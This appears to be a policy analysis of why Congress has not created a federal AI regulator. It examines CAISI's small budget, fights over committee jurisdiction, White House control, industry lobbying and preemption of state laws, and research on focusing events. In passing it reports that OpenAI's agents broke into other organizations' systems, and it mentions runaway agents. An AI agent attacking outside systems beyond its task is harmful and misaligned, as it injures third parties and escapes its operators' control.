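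A larger budget would still help. Britain's AI Security Institute has more than three times CAISI's staff and, according to Transformer, almost six times its funding.

### A cause or a sign of low priority

Money clearly limits how many models CAISI can test at once and how thoroughly. Nobody in either party seems to argue publicly that $10 million is enough. In 2025, ARI organized a letter supporting more money for NIST, and AI companies were among the signers.

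The claim that Congress cannot afford more is much harder to defend, because the same appropriators found hundreds of millions of dollars for local projects at NIST and billions for NASA. CAISI's budget is so small that the fixed total mainly forces lawmakers to decide which program should lose a little, and so far no one with enough influence has insisted that another program give up money for CAISI. Lawmakers can safely support an increase in general terms, but they would make enemies by cutting a named program to pay for it.

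A shortage of money explains even less of why the proposals for a regulator stalled. The licensing commissions and review offices that senators proposed between 2022 and 2024 failed before Congress had to decide whether to fund them. A regulator funded by fees from AI companies would also not have to compete with NASA for money.

The new Congress will be a better test of whether money is the obstacle. Democratic leaders can drop the Cut-Go protocol in January, because it is only a guideline of the outgoing Republican majority. Zoe Lofgren, who said she would have supported Obernolte's $100 million, is expected to lead the House Science Committee, according to FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’* (2026). If the new majority removes the ceiling and finishes the 2027 spending bills, and CAISI still gets $10 million, the only convincing explanation will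 be that CAISI is a low priority. Her committee may have other concerns, though. She told FedScoop it has "a lot to cover", and reversing Trump's research cuts is high on the list.

An increase to $20 million would be harder to interpret, since the House committee may have approved that amount in May, before the summer's incidents. Growth in CAISI's budget while NIST's research account shrank would be more revealing, because lawmakers would have taken money from another program to pay for it. If CAISI received the full $100 million while every bill to regulate AI companies stayed in committee, its supporters could no longer blame the budget for the lack of a regulator.

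## Whether committees, departments and the White House are the obstacle

A new AI agency would take authority from existing institutions. Congressional committees would have to share oversight, departments would lose staff or powers, and the president's advisers might lose their say over individual models. Their resistance could explain why proposals for a regulator failed before anyone had to fund one, which the budget cannot explain. It could also explain why the bills that do advance are so mild, since opponents can weaken a new agency without blocking it.

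### Why opponents help design an agency

Stanford political scientist Terry Moe argued in *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989) that American agencies often work badly because some of the people who design them want them to. An agency's supporters seldom have enough votes to pass a bill alone, so they bargain with its opponents. Opponents who can't stop the bill ask for a slow procedure or an awkward structure in return for their support. Unlike most voters, the affected industries notice such details.

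Moe's cases included two safety agencies from the early 1970s. Labor unions wanted the Labor Department to set and enforce workplace safety rules, and in 1970 Congress agreed. But business groups distrusted the department, and Congress gave appeals to a separate commission and research to another department. Two years later Congress created the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which had to invite outsiders, including trade associations, to draft each standard before writing its own. The commission issued its first standard, for swimming pool slides, nearly three years after it opened. In 1981 Congress dropped this procedure but told the commission to rely on voluntary industry standards where it could.

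Moe argues that supporters also limit the agencies they create. Because they know their opponents may one day run the agency, they write deadlines and detailed instructions into the law, which bind friendly officials as well as hostile ones. The pause in the Sanders-Casar bill is an extreme case, because a president who disliked the law could not help AI companies simply by leaving the new department empty.

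H.R. 9363, the bill to write CAISI into law, has the kind of limits Moe described. The center could not regulate anyone and would close after five years unless Congress renewed it. But these limits may not be concessions to opponents. Representative Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, may prefer a testing office to a regulator, and an expiry date is reasonable for an office whose subject changes so quickly. Moe's argument is easy to apply to any flawed agency after the fact. Confirming it for H.R. 9363 would require evidence that an opponent asked for one of these limits, and no such evidence has surfaced.

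The argument is more useful for predicting what could pass in 2027. Democrats will still need some Republican votes and Trump's signature, so people who oppose regulation would help design any regulator that became law.

David Lewis studied who controls an agency once it exists. In *Presidents and the Politics of Agency Design* (2003), he argued that presidents want officials they can direct and replace, because voters hold presidents responsible for the whole government. Members of Congress answer to a single state or district and often care more about protecting a program from a president they oppose. They can protect it by placing the agency outside the cabinet departments or giving its leaders fixed terms. Lewis found that Congress was more likely to insulate new agencies this way when the other party held the White House.

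A president can avoid that argument by creating an agency without Congress. William Howell and Lewis's *Agencies by Presidential Design* (2002) examined 425 agencies established between 1946 and 1995 and found that those created by executive decision had significantly less protection from presidential control than those Congress created by law.

The executive branch created CAISI, and Congress has still not passed a law establishing it. From January, Democrats in Congress will have a reason to want a testing office that Trump cannot control, which he will have a reason to refuse, even if they agree on how to test models.

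### The dispute over an AI committee

Congress has not decided which of its committees should handle AI. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, says the subject touches every standing committee in the Senate (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*). *The Staffer’s Guide to Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) lists a House Judiciary subcommittee that covers AI along with courts, intellectual property and the internet.

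Jurisdiction is valuable to the people who have it. A committee chair can decide whether a bill gets a hearing and can summon the head of a company to testify. Companies and campaign donors take more interest in members who can affect their business.

Obernolte met this problem while Republicans ran the House. In February 2025, after leading a bipartisan task force on AI, he told Axios (2025) that he was pushing for a select committee, a temporary panel on a particular subject. Existing committees were resisting because they thought he wanted to "steal their jurisdiction away". He denied this, saying bills could still go to two or three of those committees and he only wanted "a nucleus to get it launched". The House did not set up the committee.

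Democrats took up the idea after winning the November 2026 elections. John Hickenlooper of Colorado proposed a Senate select committee in letters to Van Hollen and Chuck Schumer of New York, the two candidates to lead the new majority. Schumer had convened technology executives and formed a bipartisan working group on AI in 2023, but Hickenlooper said there was now "a perception that we haven't done anything", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. Van Hollen supported the idea but preferred a joint committee of both chambers.

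Senators who lead committees were less enthusiastic. Ron Wyden of Oregon, who will chair the Finance Committee, wanted to see the details. Bernie Sanders, who expects to chair the committee on health, education and labor, did not immediately endorse the proposal either. He sponsors the most sweeping AI bill in the Senate, and Giella lists him among Van Hollen's supporters, so his caution can't come from a lack of interest in AI. Ted Cruz of Texas, the outgoing Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, told reporters that taking the issue away from his committee and others "makes no sense".

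In the House, Hakeem Jeffries declined in October to rule out a select panel on AI. In November the news site Semafor reported that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their jurisdictions, according to Lau and colleagues. Senate Democrats reelected Schumer on 1 December. He has not said whether he wants a new committee, but his office told reporters he has spent months preparing an AI agenda with the incoming chairs.

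Several of those chairs have their own plans. Zoe Lofgren, who is likely to lead the House Science Committee, told FedScoop that AI would be one of her three legislative priorities, along with quantum technology and fusion energy. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a six-principle framework for governing AI in October, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Regulation Emerges as Key Issue in Chris Van Hollen's Bid*. A new panel would compete with both for attention, even if it took none of their formal powers.

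Jeffries avoided this conflict in December 2025, when he set up a Democratic commission on AI. According to the Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren (2025), he made Lofgren and Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the Energy and Commerce Committee, co-chairs because of their committee posts. The commission had no authority over bills, so the committee leaders gave up nothing by joining it.

Van Hollen's proposed joint committee might have the same weakness. He says it would complement the existing committees and leave their legislative work to them, IBTimes UK reported. It could investigate and draft bills, but the chairs of those committees would still decide whether the bills got a vote. Congress gave far more power to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which from 1946 handled nearly all nuclear legislation and could send bills straight to the floor of both chambers. By the 1970s critics considered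 it too close to the nuclear industry, and in 1977 Congress abolished it and divided its work among other committees. The present chairs can fairly argue that the AI industry would find one committee easier to win over than several.

Congressional leaders also have ways around a reluctant committee. When the speaker refers a House bill to several committees, he names one as primary and can set deadlines for the rest. Jeffries could move an AI bill past several chairs this way if he cared enough about it to anger them. In the Senate, Van Hollen has endorsed a bipartisan proposal to speed up floor votes on certain bills. Only bills that a committee had approved would qualify, so chairs would still control which bills advance, and those bills would need a two-thirds majority to pass.

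The House can settle the matter in January by a simple majority. Its decisions on select committees will appear in the rules package it adopts when the new Congress meets, according to the National Law Review's *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections*.

### Why departments prefer coordination

James Q. Wilson argued in *Bureaucracy* (1989) that agency heads defend their territory because they often care more about autonomy than about a larger budget. They want tasks that no rival shares and avoid arrangements that let outsiders direct their work.

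A coordinating body threatens departments' autonomy much less than a new agency does. A department that loses an argument in an interagency meeting keeps its staff, budget and legal powers. If Congress created an AI regulator, Commerce could permanently lose CAISI and some of its control over which models a company may offer.

Many coordinating bodies also work by consensus, which gives each member something close to a veto. One is the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which the Treasury chairs. In December 2024 its members could not agree on whether Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel endangered national security, so they referred the question to President Biden, who blocked the deal in January. No department had to accept a decision it opposed, but the committee's long review ended without a decision.

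Trump's Super Intelligence Force does not change the departments' powers. Several of its members run departments or agencies, so recommending a separate regulator in their report to Trump might mean giving up their own powers.

There is reason to expect departments to resist a new AI agency, but little direct evidence that they have. No department appears to have publicly opposed one, and none needed to after the White House rejected any new rulemaking body in March. The argument relies mostly on older cases, such as the military services' resistance in 1947 to losing their independence.

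The decision to take Anthropic's Mythos model offline provides more evidence about rivalry among individual officials. Transformer, citing Politico, names seven people who weighed in when the White House first responded to Mythos. They included the treasury and commerce secretaries, the national cyber director and several White House aides, but not CAISI's director, Chris Fall. A regulator with legal responsibility for the decision would have displaced most of the seven, so officials in their position have a reason to prefer the current arrangement.

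### The White House and CAISI

The White House already controls CAISI, so it doesn't need to resist the center as it might resist a new agency. In April 2026 it removed the center's director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns was a respected former Anthropic researcher, and Transformer reports that the administration's hostility to Anthropic was part of the reason. In May the Commerce Department deleted, without explanation, a section of its website about the center's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments of particular models.

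Fall, who had worked at the Energy Department during Trump's first term, replaced Burns in April and resigned about three months later. Financial Express reported that the Commerce Department gave no reason. In November, it emerged that officials at the center had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

Critics of that arrangement told the Associated Press that the White House could alter or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research and advocacy group, said the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that requires secrecy and executive discretion, and that this pushes aside risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. Staff who answer to the president's aides may also hesitate to report a danger that would embarrass him, even if nobody tells them to keep quiet.

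The more favorable reading is that CAISI needs access to the White House more than distance from it, because its tests seem to have had little influence on the decision about Anthropic's models. If its officials spoke to the White House regularly, they might at least be present when the next such decision is made.

The example of Britain's AI Security Institute suggests that a testing office can have access to political leaders without keeping all its findings secret. It has a direct link to the prime minister, and companies publish some of what it finds. According to Transformer, OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute discovered and none from CAISI. CAISI may still have found some, since companies choose what to include and the center may share some results only in secret.

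Publication is therefore a better test of CAISI's independence than its place on an organization chart. The center stopped publishing its assessments months before the new reporting line became public, so the new line probably did not cause the stoppage. The center could have a good reason to withhold some results, such as keeping attackers from learning about a weakness. But the White House did not answer the Associated Press' specific questions about the center, and in November the center still had no permanent director. The case for access would be more convincing if the White House filled that post and let the reports resume.

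The administration may also have less use for government testing now that it relies on companies to police themselves. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asked what role government evaluators have if the largest companies are encouraged to set up their own evaluations or hire outside evaluators.

None of this directly explains the lack of a regulator, because CAISI has no power over companies. The export controls on Anthropic are more informative. Trump was evidently willing to restrict an AI company, but not to create a standing approval procedure that might have restricted his own choices. Lewis's account of presidents would lead one to expect this. Trump's advisers could instead argue that licensing would slow every developer, while an emergency order affects only one.

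### Separating turf from policy

The House Science Committee's 29 to 0 vote for H.R. 9363 shows that existing institutions do not always resist a permanent AI office. Republicans voted to write CAISI into law in the same month that a Republican administration stopped it from publishing its assessments. But the committee oversees NIST, where CAISI would stay, so its members gave up no jurisdiction and, if anything, would have gained a more important office to oversee.

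Some of the committee's members have privately considered moving CAISI to the Defense Department, even though the armed services committees would probably then take over much of its oversight. They were putting what they saw as the center's effectiveness ahead of their own committee's authority. The bill they approved, however, would not move the center.

Disputes over jurisdiction are hard to distinguish from disputes over policy because the same person can have both motives. In 2007 Speaker Nancy Pelosi proposed a select committee on global warming. John Dingell of Michigan, who chaired the Energy and Commerce Committee, compared such panels to feathers on a fish, and Pelosi set up the select committee without the power to write bills. Dingell was defending his jurisdiction, but he was also a longtime ally of Detroit's carmakers, who opposed strict limits on emissions. In November 2008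 House Democrats replaced him with Henry Waxman of California, who wanted such limits. A bill to cap greenhouse gas emissions passed Waxman's committee and then the House by the end of June 2009. The committee's jurisdiction had barely changed, which suggests that Dingell's policy views had been a bigger obstacle than his defense of jurisdiction. The comparison is imperfect because Democrats had also gained seats and the presidency.

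A similar comparison could work for AI if bills proposed the same powers for different departments. A member who opposes licensing by the Energy Department but accepts it from Commerce is probably protecting jurisdiction, while one who opposes licensing by any department disagrees with the policy. Amendments can also help to show the motive. Someone protecting a committee or department will usually ask for a right to be consulted or to review the bill, whereas someone who objects to regulation will try to remove the penalties.

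By this standard, the fight over an AI committee looks mostly like a dispute over jurisdiction. Committee leaders resisted the idea under a Republican majority in 2025 and again as Democrats prepared to take over. Cruz objected to a new panel but told reporters he hoped both parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk.

The dispute over a regulator seems to be mostly about policy. Trump's framework opposes a new rulemaking body wherever Congress might put it. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described a split between Democrats who wanted to compromise with Republicans and those who wanted sweeping rules, and reported that a leading House Democrat had undercut a bipartisan draft. Obernolte and Lori Trahan also disagree about what the FRONTIER Act should contain. According to Lau and colleagues, Politico reported that Trahan's new version would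 override state AI laws only where they are weaker than the federal one. Sending the bill to a different committee would not settle how much power the states should keep.

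## Whether lobbying and the fight over state laws are the obstacle

The companies that have to obey state laws have the most at stake in how much power the states keep. Much of the AI industry wants Congress to override those laws and has spent heavily to elect members who agree. Critics suspect that this spending is also stopping Congress from creating a federal regulator.

### Why companies have the advantage

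James Q. Wilson's *The Politics of Regulation* (1980) sorted policies by who pays for them and who gains, which helps explain why companies organize over AI licensing and the public usually does not. Licensing frontier models would cost a handful of developers a great deal, while each American would gain a somewhat lower risk of disaster. A developer facing a delayed release can easily justify hiring lobbyists, but few voters would find it worth their time to read the bill.

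Such laws sometimes pass. Congress ordered federal safety standards for cars in 1966, after Ralph Nader publicized dangerous designs and General Motors hired detectives to investigate him. Wilson called this entrepreneurial politics because it depends on someone who can rouse people who each have little at stake.

He expected a more even contest when both the costs and the benefits fall on organized groups. AI policy has moved in that direction since 2025, because people who want regulation now have money too.

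### Spending on both sides

Meta spent roughly $26 million on lobbying in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each, according to federal disclosure filings. These totals are hard to interpret because Meta lobbies on many subjects besides AI, and the filings list the bills a company lobbied on but not its position on them.

Election spending is easier to interpret. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to candidates. It raised more than $125 million in 2025, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. It supports candidates who favor a single national approach to AI. Meta planned to spend $65 million on state races, according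 to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026).

Public First Action, which supports candidates who want more oversight, had raised $80 million before the election, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reported that Public First spent more than $63 million on the midterms, by its own count, and its opponent Leading the Future spent at least $54 million. Supporters of regulation were not badly outspent in these races, but so much of their money came from one AI developer that the totals are weak evidence that the public is organizing itself.

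The two groups fought hardest over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law and ran for Congress. Leading the Future put $8 million into defeating him in the Democratic primary in June. Public First spent $15 million to help him, and he still lost. His defeat may deter other legislators from writing similar laws even if the advertisements didn't cause it, because they cannot know how much the advertisements mattered. The fight also lost Leading the Future support, as Brockman dropped plans to give it a second $25 million after OpenAI's employees protested.

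Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates, of whom 41 won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. Many of Leading the Future's candidates were running in safe seats, so its higher win rate doesn't show that it has more influence. A donation also doesn't show that a politician changed position to get it. The group supported Representative Jay Obernolte in his 2026 primary, but he had backed a freeze on state AI laws before the group existed. It also spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the incoming governor of Florida, who then supported state AI rules that its donors oppose.

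Money may be more effective at blocking bills in Congress than at getting them passed. A bill can fail at many stages, so its opponents need to win at only one. NDTV Profit noted that access to a few lawmakers can be enough to block a bill or extract concessions.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic want

The largest developers no longer oppose federal rules as a group. Axios (2025) reported in March that leading AI companies had stopped "begging for regulation" and were talking about growth and competition with China. Eighteen months later, after OpenAI's agents had broken into other organizations' systems, the company's chief lobbyist called for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation". Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, urged Congress to pass a law before adjourning, but wanted the law to cover only the few laboratories that build the most capable models.

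OpenAI (2026) had already asked Congress in June to make CAISI the government's main institution for frontier AI safety and to require it to evaluate the most capable models. OpenAI also wanted CAISI to build up a field of independent assessors. It wanted a comprehensive federal law, once in place, to override state laws on the same risks.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's proposal specified preemption of state laws, which would benefit companies, "far more fully" than the methods for measuring danger, the thresholds, or the institutions that would assess models. Congress could override state laws on the day it passed such a bill, while the federal tests meant to replace them might take years to develop.

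About a week later, Anthropic (2026) asked for a stronger regulator but did not choose a department to house it. The proposed agency could fine companies for releasing models with inadequate safeguards, forbid them to release more until they had fixed violations, and in extreme cases restrict models already in use. Anthropic suggested two possible limits to prevent abuse: the agency might have to go to court for these remedies, or it might be allowed to act only on listed violations rather than on its own judgment of the danger. The second limit could be serious, because the agency might have no grounds to act if an outside evaluator wrongly cleared a model.

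Anthropic also set stricter conditions for preemption. It argued that Congress should override state laws only if the federal law is at least as strong as the measures Anthropic proposes, and only on the subjects that the federal law covers.

The two companies disagree about what powers a regulator should have, and OpenAI's president has helped pay for Leading the Future, a campaign that takes a third position. Its nonprofit arm urged Congress to adopt the White House framework, which rejects any new rulemaking body, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered*. These positions differ too much to be described as the view of "the industry."

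OpenAI's September statement endorsed four California bills but none in Congress. On federal legislation, it said only that it expected to support legislation that "materially raises the safety bar". Outsiders cannot tell how much OpenAI would give up to get a federal bill with binding powers until it backs a particular one and lobbies for it.

### How preemption became the price of a federal body

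State laws give companies a reason to want Congress to act. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 AI bills introduced in state legislatures in 2025 and 131 enacted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The group's economist estimated that federal preemption of state AI laws would improve federal finances by about $600 billion through 2035. Nearly all of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster adoption of AI, so the figure depends on the group's assumptions.

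The industry's allies first tried to preempt state AI laws while offering almost nothing in exchange. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on those laws from a budget bill. An attempt to attach preemption to the defense authorization bill for fiscal 2026 also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). After that, supporters of preemption needed something to offer Democrats, and a federal body was the obvious choice.

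Obernolte spent months looking for a Democratic partner before Representative Lori Trahan agreed. She later said she decided to act because of Anthropic's Mythos model, which could find software flaws on an unprecedented scale. On 4 June 2026 they released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would make CAISI much stronger and impose a three-year freeze on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still regulate how people and businesses use AI. Trahan told Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, that she would not support preemption without a meaningful federal standard, which she described as just a moratorium.

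CAISI would have gained more from this draft than from H.R. 9363. Bullock (2026) explains in *Congress Should Do Something* that the draft would have moved the center out of NIST, authorized $100 million a year for it and let it write binding rules. The center would also have licensed the auditors that the largest developers had to hire. However, a developer that hired an auditor and opened its records might not have had to fix what the auditor found.

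Since 2025 the sponsors of preemption have offered more federal regulation and asked the states to give up less:

| Proposal | State laws overridden | Federal measures in exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Most laws aimed specifically at AI, for ten years | Almost none |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws on developing models, for three years | CAISI with $100 million a year and power to write rules |
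| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties for developers on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting | Licensed auditors and emergency powers for the commerce secretary |
| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Only laws less protective than the federal one | The same, with more incident reporting and audits |

### Why the bargain fell apart

Combining two proposals can win votes that neither would get alone. Suppose that 40 senators want a regulator, another 40 want preemption of state laws, and the other 20 want neither. Neither proposal can reach 60 votes alone. A bill that includes both can get 80, provided each group cares more about what it gains than about what it gives up. But if 21 of the senators who want a regulator would rather keep state laws than gain a regulator, the combined bill gets only 59 votes and fails.

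Congress made a trade of this kind in 2016, when it gave the Environmental Protection Agency stronger powers over toxic chemicals and limited new state restrictions on chemicals the agency was reviewing. Chemical companies supported the law, and the House passed it 403 to 12. The law left many existing state restrictions in place, so supporters of state regulation gave up less than they might have feared.

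The Great American AI Act would have overridden state laws already in force, including a California requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data. Unions and consumer groups objected at once, as did groups that want federal regulation of frontier models. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called preemption a "generational mistake" in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The leaders of the House Democratic commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". One of them, Frank Pallone, is the senior Democrat on the Energy and Commerce Committee, and the FRONTIER Act is now before that committee.

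State lawmakers in both parties also opposed the freeze. In June, 203 of them from 42 states signed a letter against it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). One was Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whose own AI safety bill had died in February after the White House sent the state senate's leader a letter saying it was "categorically opposed". If the administration can stop some state laws with a letter, it has less reason to accept a federal regulator in exchange for preemption.

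The draft's wording created more opposition than necessary. Bullock thinks courts would probably look at a state law's effect as well as its text. In 2012 the Supreme Court overturned a California ban on selling meat from pigs that could not walk, because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could do. By the same reasoning, a state law on chatbots for children might count as a law on development if a company could obey it only by retraining its model. That possibility led child-safety advocates to oppose a bill that offered them little. Bullock believes most safety advocates would have supported the draft or stayed neutral if it had clearly overridden only state laws on catastrophic risk.

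The draft was also too broad for Congress's committees. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that as a single bill it would have gone to as many as eight of them, so its drafters split it along committee lines. H.R. 9363 offered CAISI a fifth of the draft's funding and no power to regulate. The rules for developers and a narrower form of preemption went into the FRONTIER Act. The split got the science bills through committee, but it also undid the trade, because members could now vote for a better testing office without giving supporters of preemption anything in return. Obernolte hoped to recombine the bills for a floor vote in December.

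On 19 November Trahan changed the terms with an outline that adopts "floor preemption", which leaves stricter state laws in force. Obernolte has not signed on. Companies would lose most of the benefit of preemption, because they would have to obey both the federal law and any stricter law in California or New York. The change also removes most Democrats' main objection to the bill. Her party's victory that month probably made the change easier, since from January she will need Republican votes only in the Senate.

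The disagreement over preempting state AI laws may be narrower than it looks. OpenAI and Anthropic both accept preemption limited to the risks a federal law covers, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* would accept it too if the federal law met certain minimum conditions. The three organizations differ mostly on how strong that law must be. But none of them votes on the legislation, and Trump's framework proposes preemption without a new rulemaking body.

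### Bills that failed with companies' support

Several bills that AI companies support have not passed, which suggests that lobbying is not the main obstacle. In October 2024 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft were among more than 60 organizations that asked Congress to write CAISI into law by the end of the year, but both bills that committees had already approved lapsed. Two large technology trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, backed the Great American AI Act, but its sponsors never introduced it in its original form.

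Privacy law offers an older example. In July 2022 a House committee voted 53 to 2 for the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, which would have created a privacy bureau inside the Federal Trade Commission and overridden most state privacy laws. Several large technology companies supported a national standard. Speaker Nancy Pelosi objected that the act would weaken protections in California, her home state, and the bill never reached the floor.

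These cases are strong evidence against the claim that companies are blocking CAISI, but weaker evidence that they aren't blocking a regulator. Companies may sign a letter supporting a testing office and then have their lobbyists work on preemption or chip exports instead. They also give up very little by supporting an office that depends on their consent. In the states, where more bills pass, CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that modest laws mirroring the industry's own practices succeeded, while the most demanding bills did not. This could be because companies can stop the rules they dislike, or because most legislators are cautious.

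### What would settle the question

The drafts of the FRONTIER Act could provide direct evidence of lobbying's influence. Its sponsors asked companies and advocacy groups for comments on the June text. If those comments became public, anyone could check whether the sponsors removed a power after a company objected to it. The incoming committee chairs could also subpoena companies' messages to the White House, where lobbying may matter most because one person can veto a bill.

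Trahan's revision could provide a good test in 2027 because it would distinguish support for federal rules from opposition to state ones. If OpenAI endorsed the revision and lobbied for it, but it still could not win four Republican senators, company opposition would be a poor explanation for the failure. If OpenAI refused because stricter state laws would survive, that would show that its call for mandatory rules depended on preemption. The strongest evidence of company influence would be if Republican senators who had supported the July version abandoned the new one after companies did, particularly if those senators had no earlier record of opposing state AI laws.

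## Whether it takes a disaster or voter demand

Companies have the most influence over laws that few voters care about. After Ralph Nader made car safety a public cause in 1966, carmakers could not stop Congress from regulating them. Until 2026 nothing had stirred similar public concern about AI safety, which may be why Congress has not created a regulator. Two events in 2026 help test this explanation. In July OpenAI's agents attacked another company, and in November more than half of voters told pollsters that AI and data centers had strongly influenced their vote.

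### How a disaster can change policy

For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon interviewed people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. He concluded that the government usually makes a major change only when three things come together. Officials must be paying attention to a problem, someone must have a workable proposal, and the politics must be favorable. The politics depends on who holds office, what interest groups want and what politicians think the national mood is. Kingdon called these three the problem, policy and politics streams because each develops largely independently of the others.

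When the streams meet, a "window of opportunity" opens, usually briefly. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out that most windows close unused, because attention moves to another problem before officials can work out a solution from scratch. A proposal therefore has to be ready in advance, and somebody has to promote it. *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change*, by Petridou, Sparf and colleagues, calls such promoters "policy entrepreneurs" and argues that the streams would not join without them.

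A disaster can draw attention to a problem. Kingdon used the term "focusing event" loosely, for anything from a plane crash to a politician's own illness. Thomas Birkland, in *After Disaster*, made the term more precise by studying earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. According to *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), his definition covers sudden, relatively rare events that do harm or reveal the possibility of worse harm. The harm must fall mainly on one place or community, and policymakers and the public must learn of the event at almost the same time. Birkland calls these *potential* focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand which will change policy.

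The 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska prompted Congress to pass the Oil Pollution Act the following year, after years of argument about who should pay for spills. School shootings also get enormous attention but seldom lead to major policy changes, partly because each side promotes its own account of the cause. The number of deaths doesn't determine whether policy changes either. COVID-19 had killed more than two million people when DeLeo and colleagues wrote, but it spread over months and experts had expected a pandemic. They found that it dominated the agenda in Congress but had not yet produced robust lessons for similar hazards.

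One event is often not enough to change policy. Kingdon thought that officials could dismiss a single accident as a fluke but would see a trend in two that came close together. DeLeo and colleagues cite later research that also found that windows for policy change tend to open as experience accumulates.

The closest precedent for AI so far may be the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which Birkland (2019) discusses in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*. Part of a reactor core melted, but the accident did no visible damage and by all accounts killed no one. Oil companies avoided testifying about the *Exxon Valdez* spill, but the nuclear industry was happy to talk to Congress about Three Mile Island and presented the accident as proof that its backup systems worked. An AI developer that detects and contains its own runaway agents could make the same argument.

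Congress does not always wait for a disaster before it acts. It split the Atomic Energy Commission and created a separate nuclear regulator five years before the Three Mile Island accident, after public confidence in nuclear power had begun to fall.

### Which disaster spending voters reward

Politicians have less reason to prepare for a disaster if voters only reward them for helping afterward. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) tested whether voters behave this way. They matched presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 in nearly all of the 3,141 US counties with records of natural disasters and federal spending. They compared each county with itself over time, so that its usual loyalty to one party would not distort the result, and allowed for national swings.

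Disaster relief won votes for the president's party. If federal relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the party could expect to gain about 0.77 percentage points there. At the average rate, one additional vote cost about $27,000 in relief. Spending on preparedness, such as flood control or earthquake planning, had no detectable effect on the vote. Federal spending was consistent with these incentives. From 1985 to 2004 the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief, about 16 times the $195 million it spent on preparedness.

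Preparedness was nevertheless a very good investment. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a 1 percent increase in preparedness spending over two election cycles, about $6.7 million, prevented $49.4 million of damage in the next cycle, or $7.37 for each dollar spent. Later cycles benefit too, but by less, because flood walls wear out and money saved later is worth less than money saved now. With 6 percent depreciation and 4 percent interest a year, each four-year cycle's savings are worth about a third less than the previous cycle's, and the total comes to about $15 for each dollar spent. This is an average for the projects the government funded. If it funded the most urgent ones first, the next project would save less.

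Healy and Malhotra are less certain about why voters behave this way. Relief paid directly to individuals, such as compensation for lost crops, won votes, but collective relief, such as clearing debris, did not. Preparedness is nearly always collective, which may be part of the reason voters don't reward it. Healy and Malhotra found less support for the idea that voters credit the wrong president, because voters also ignored projects that began and ended within a single term.

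In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) dispute the conclusion that voters don't value prevention. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and found that 69 percent would put prevention before relief, while 20 percent would put relief first. Majorities of Trump voters and of people who distrust the government also preferred prevention. The gap hardly changed after people read arguments for both. People may favor prevention in surveys because it sounds noble, but ballot measures on disaster prevention passed as often as other ballot measures.

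Both studies can be right if voters want prevention but rarely find out who provided it. News crews are more likely to film a president handing out aid than an engineer inspecting a levee. Healy and Malhotra found a hint of this in Project Impact, a federal program of the late 1990s that gave selected communities $500,000 or $1 million to prepare for disasters with the involvement of local businesses and leaders. The change in the Democratic vote from 1996 to 2000 was 1.9 points more favorable to the party in those communities than elsewhere, although other differences between the communities could explain it.

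If visibility is the problem, CAISI is badly placed to win public support, since voters would not know if a developer had fixed a dangerous flaw because of the agency's unpublished tests.

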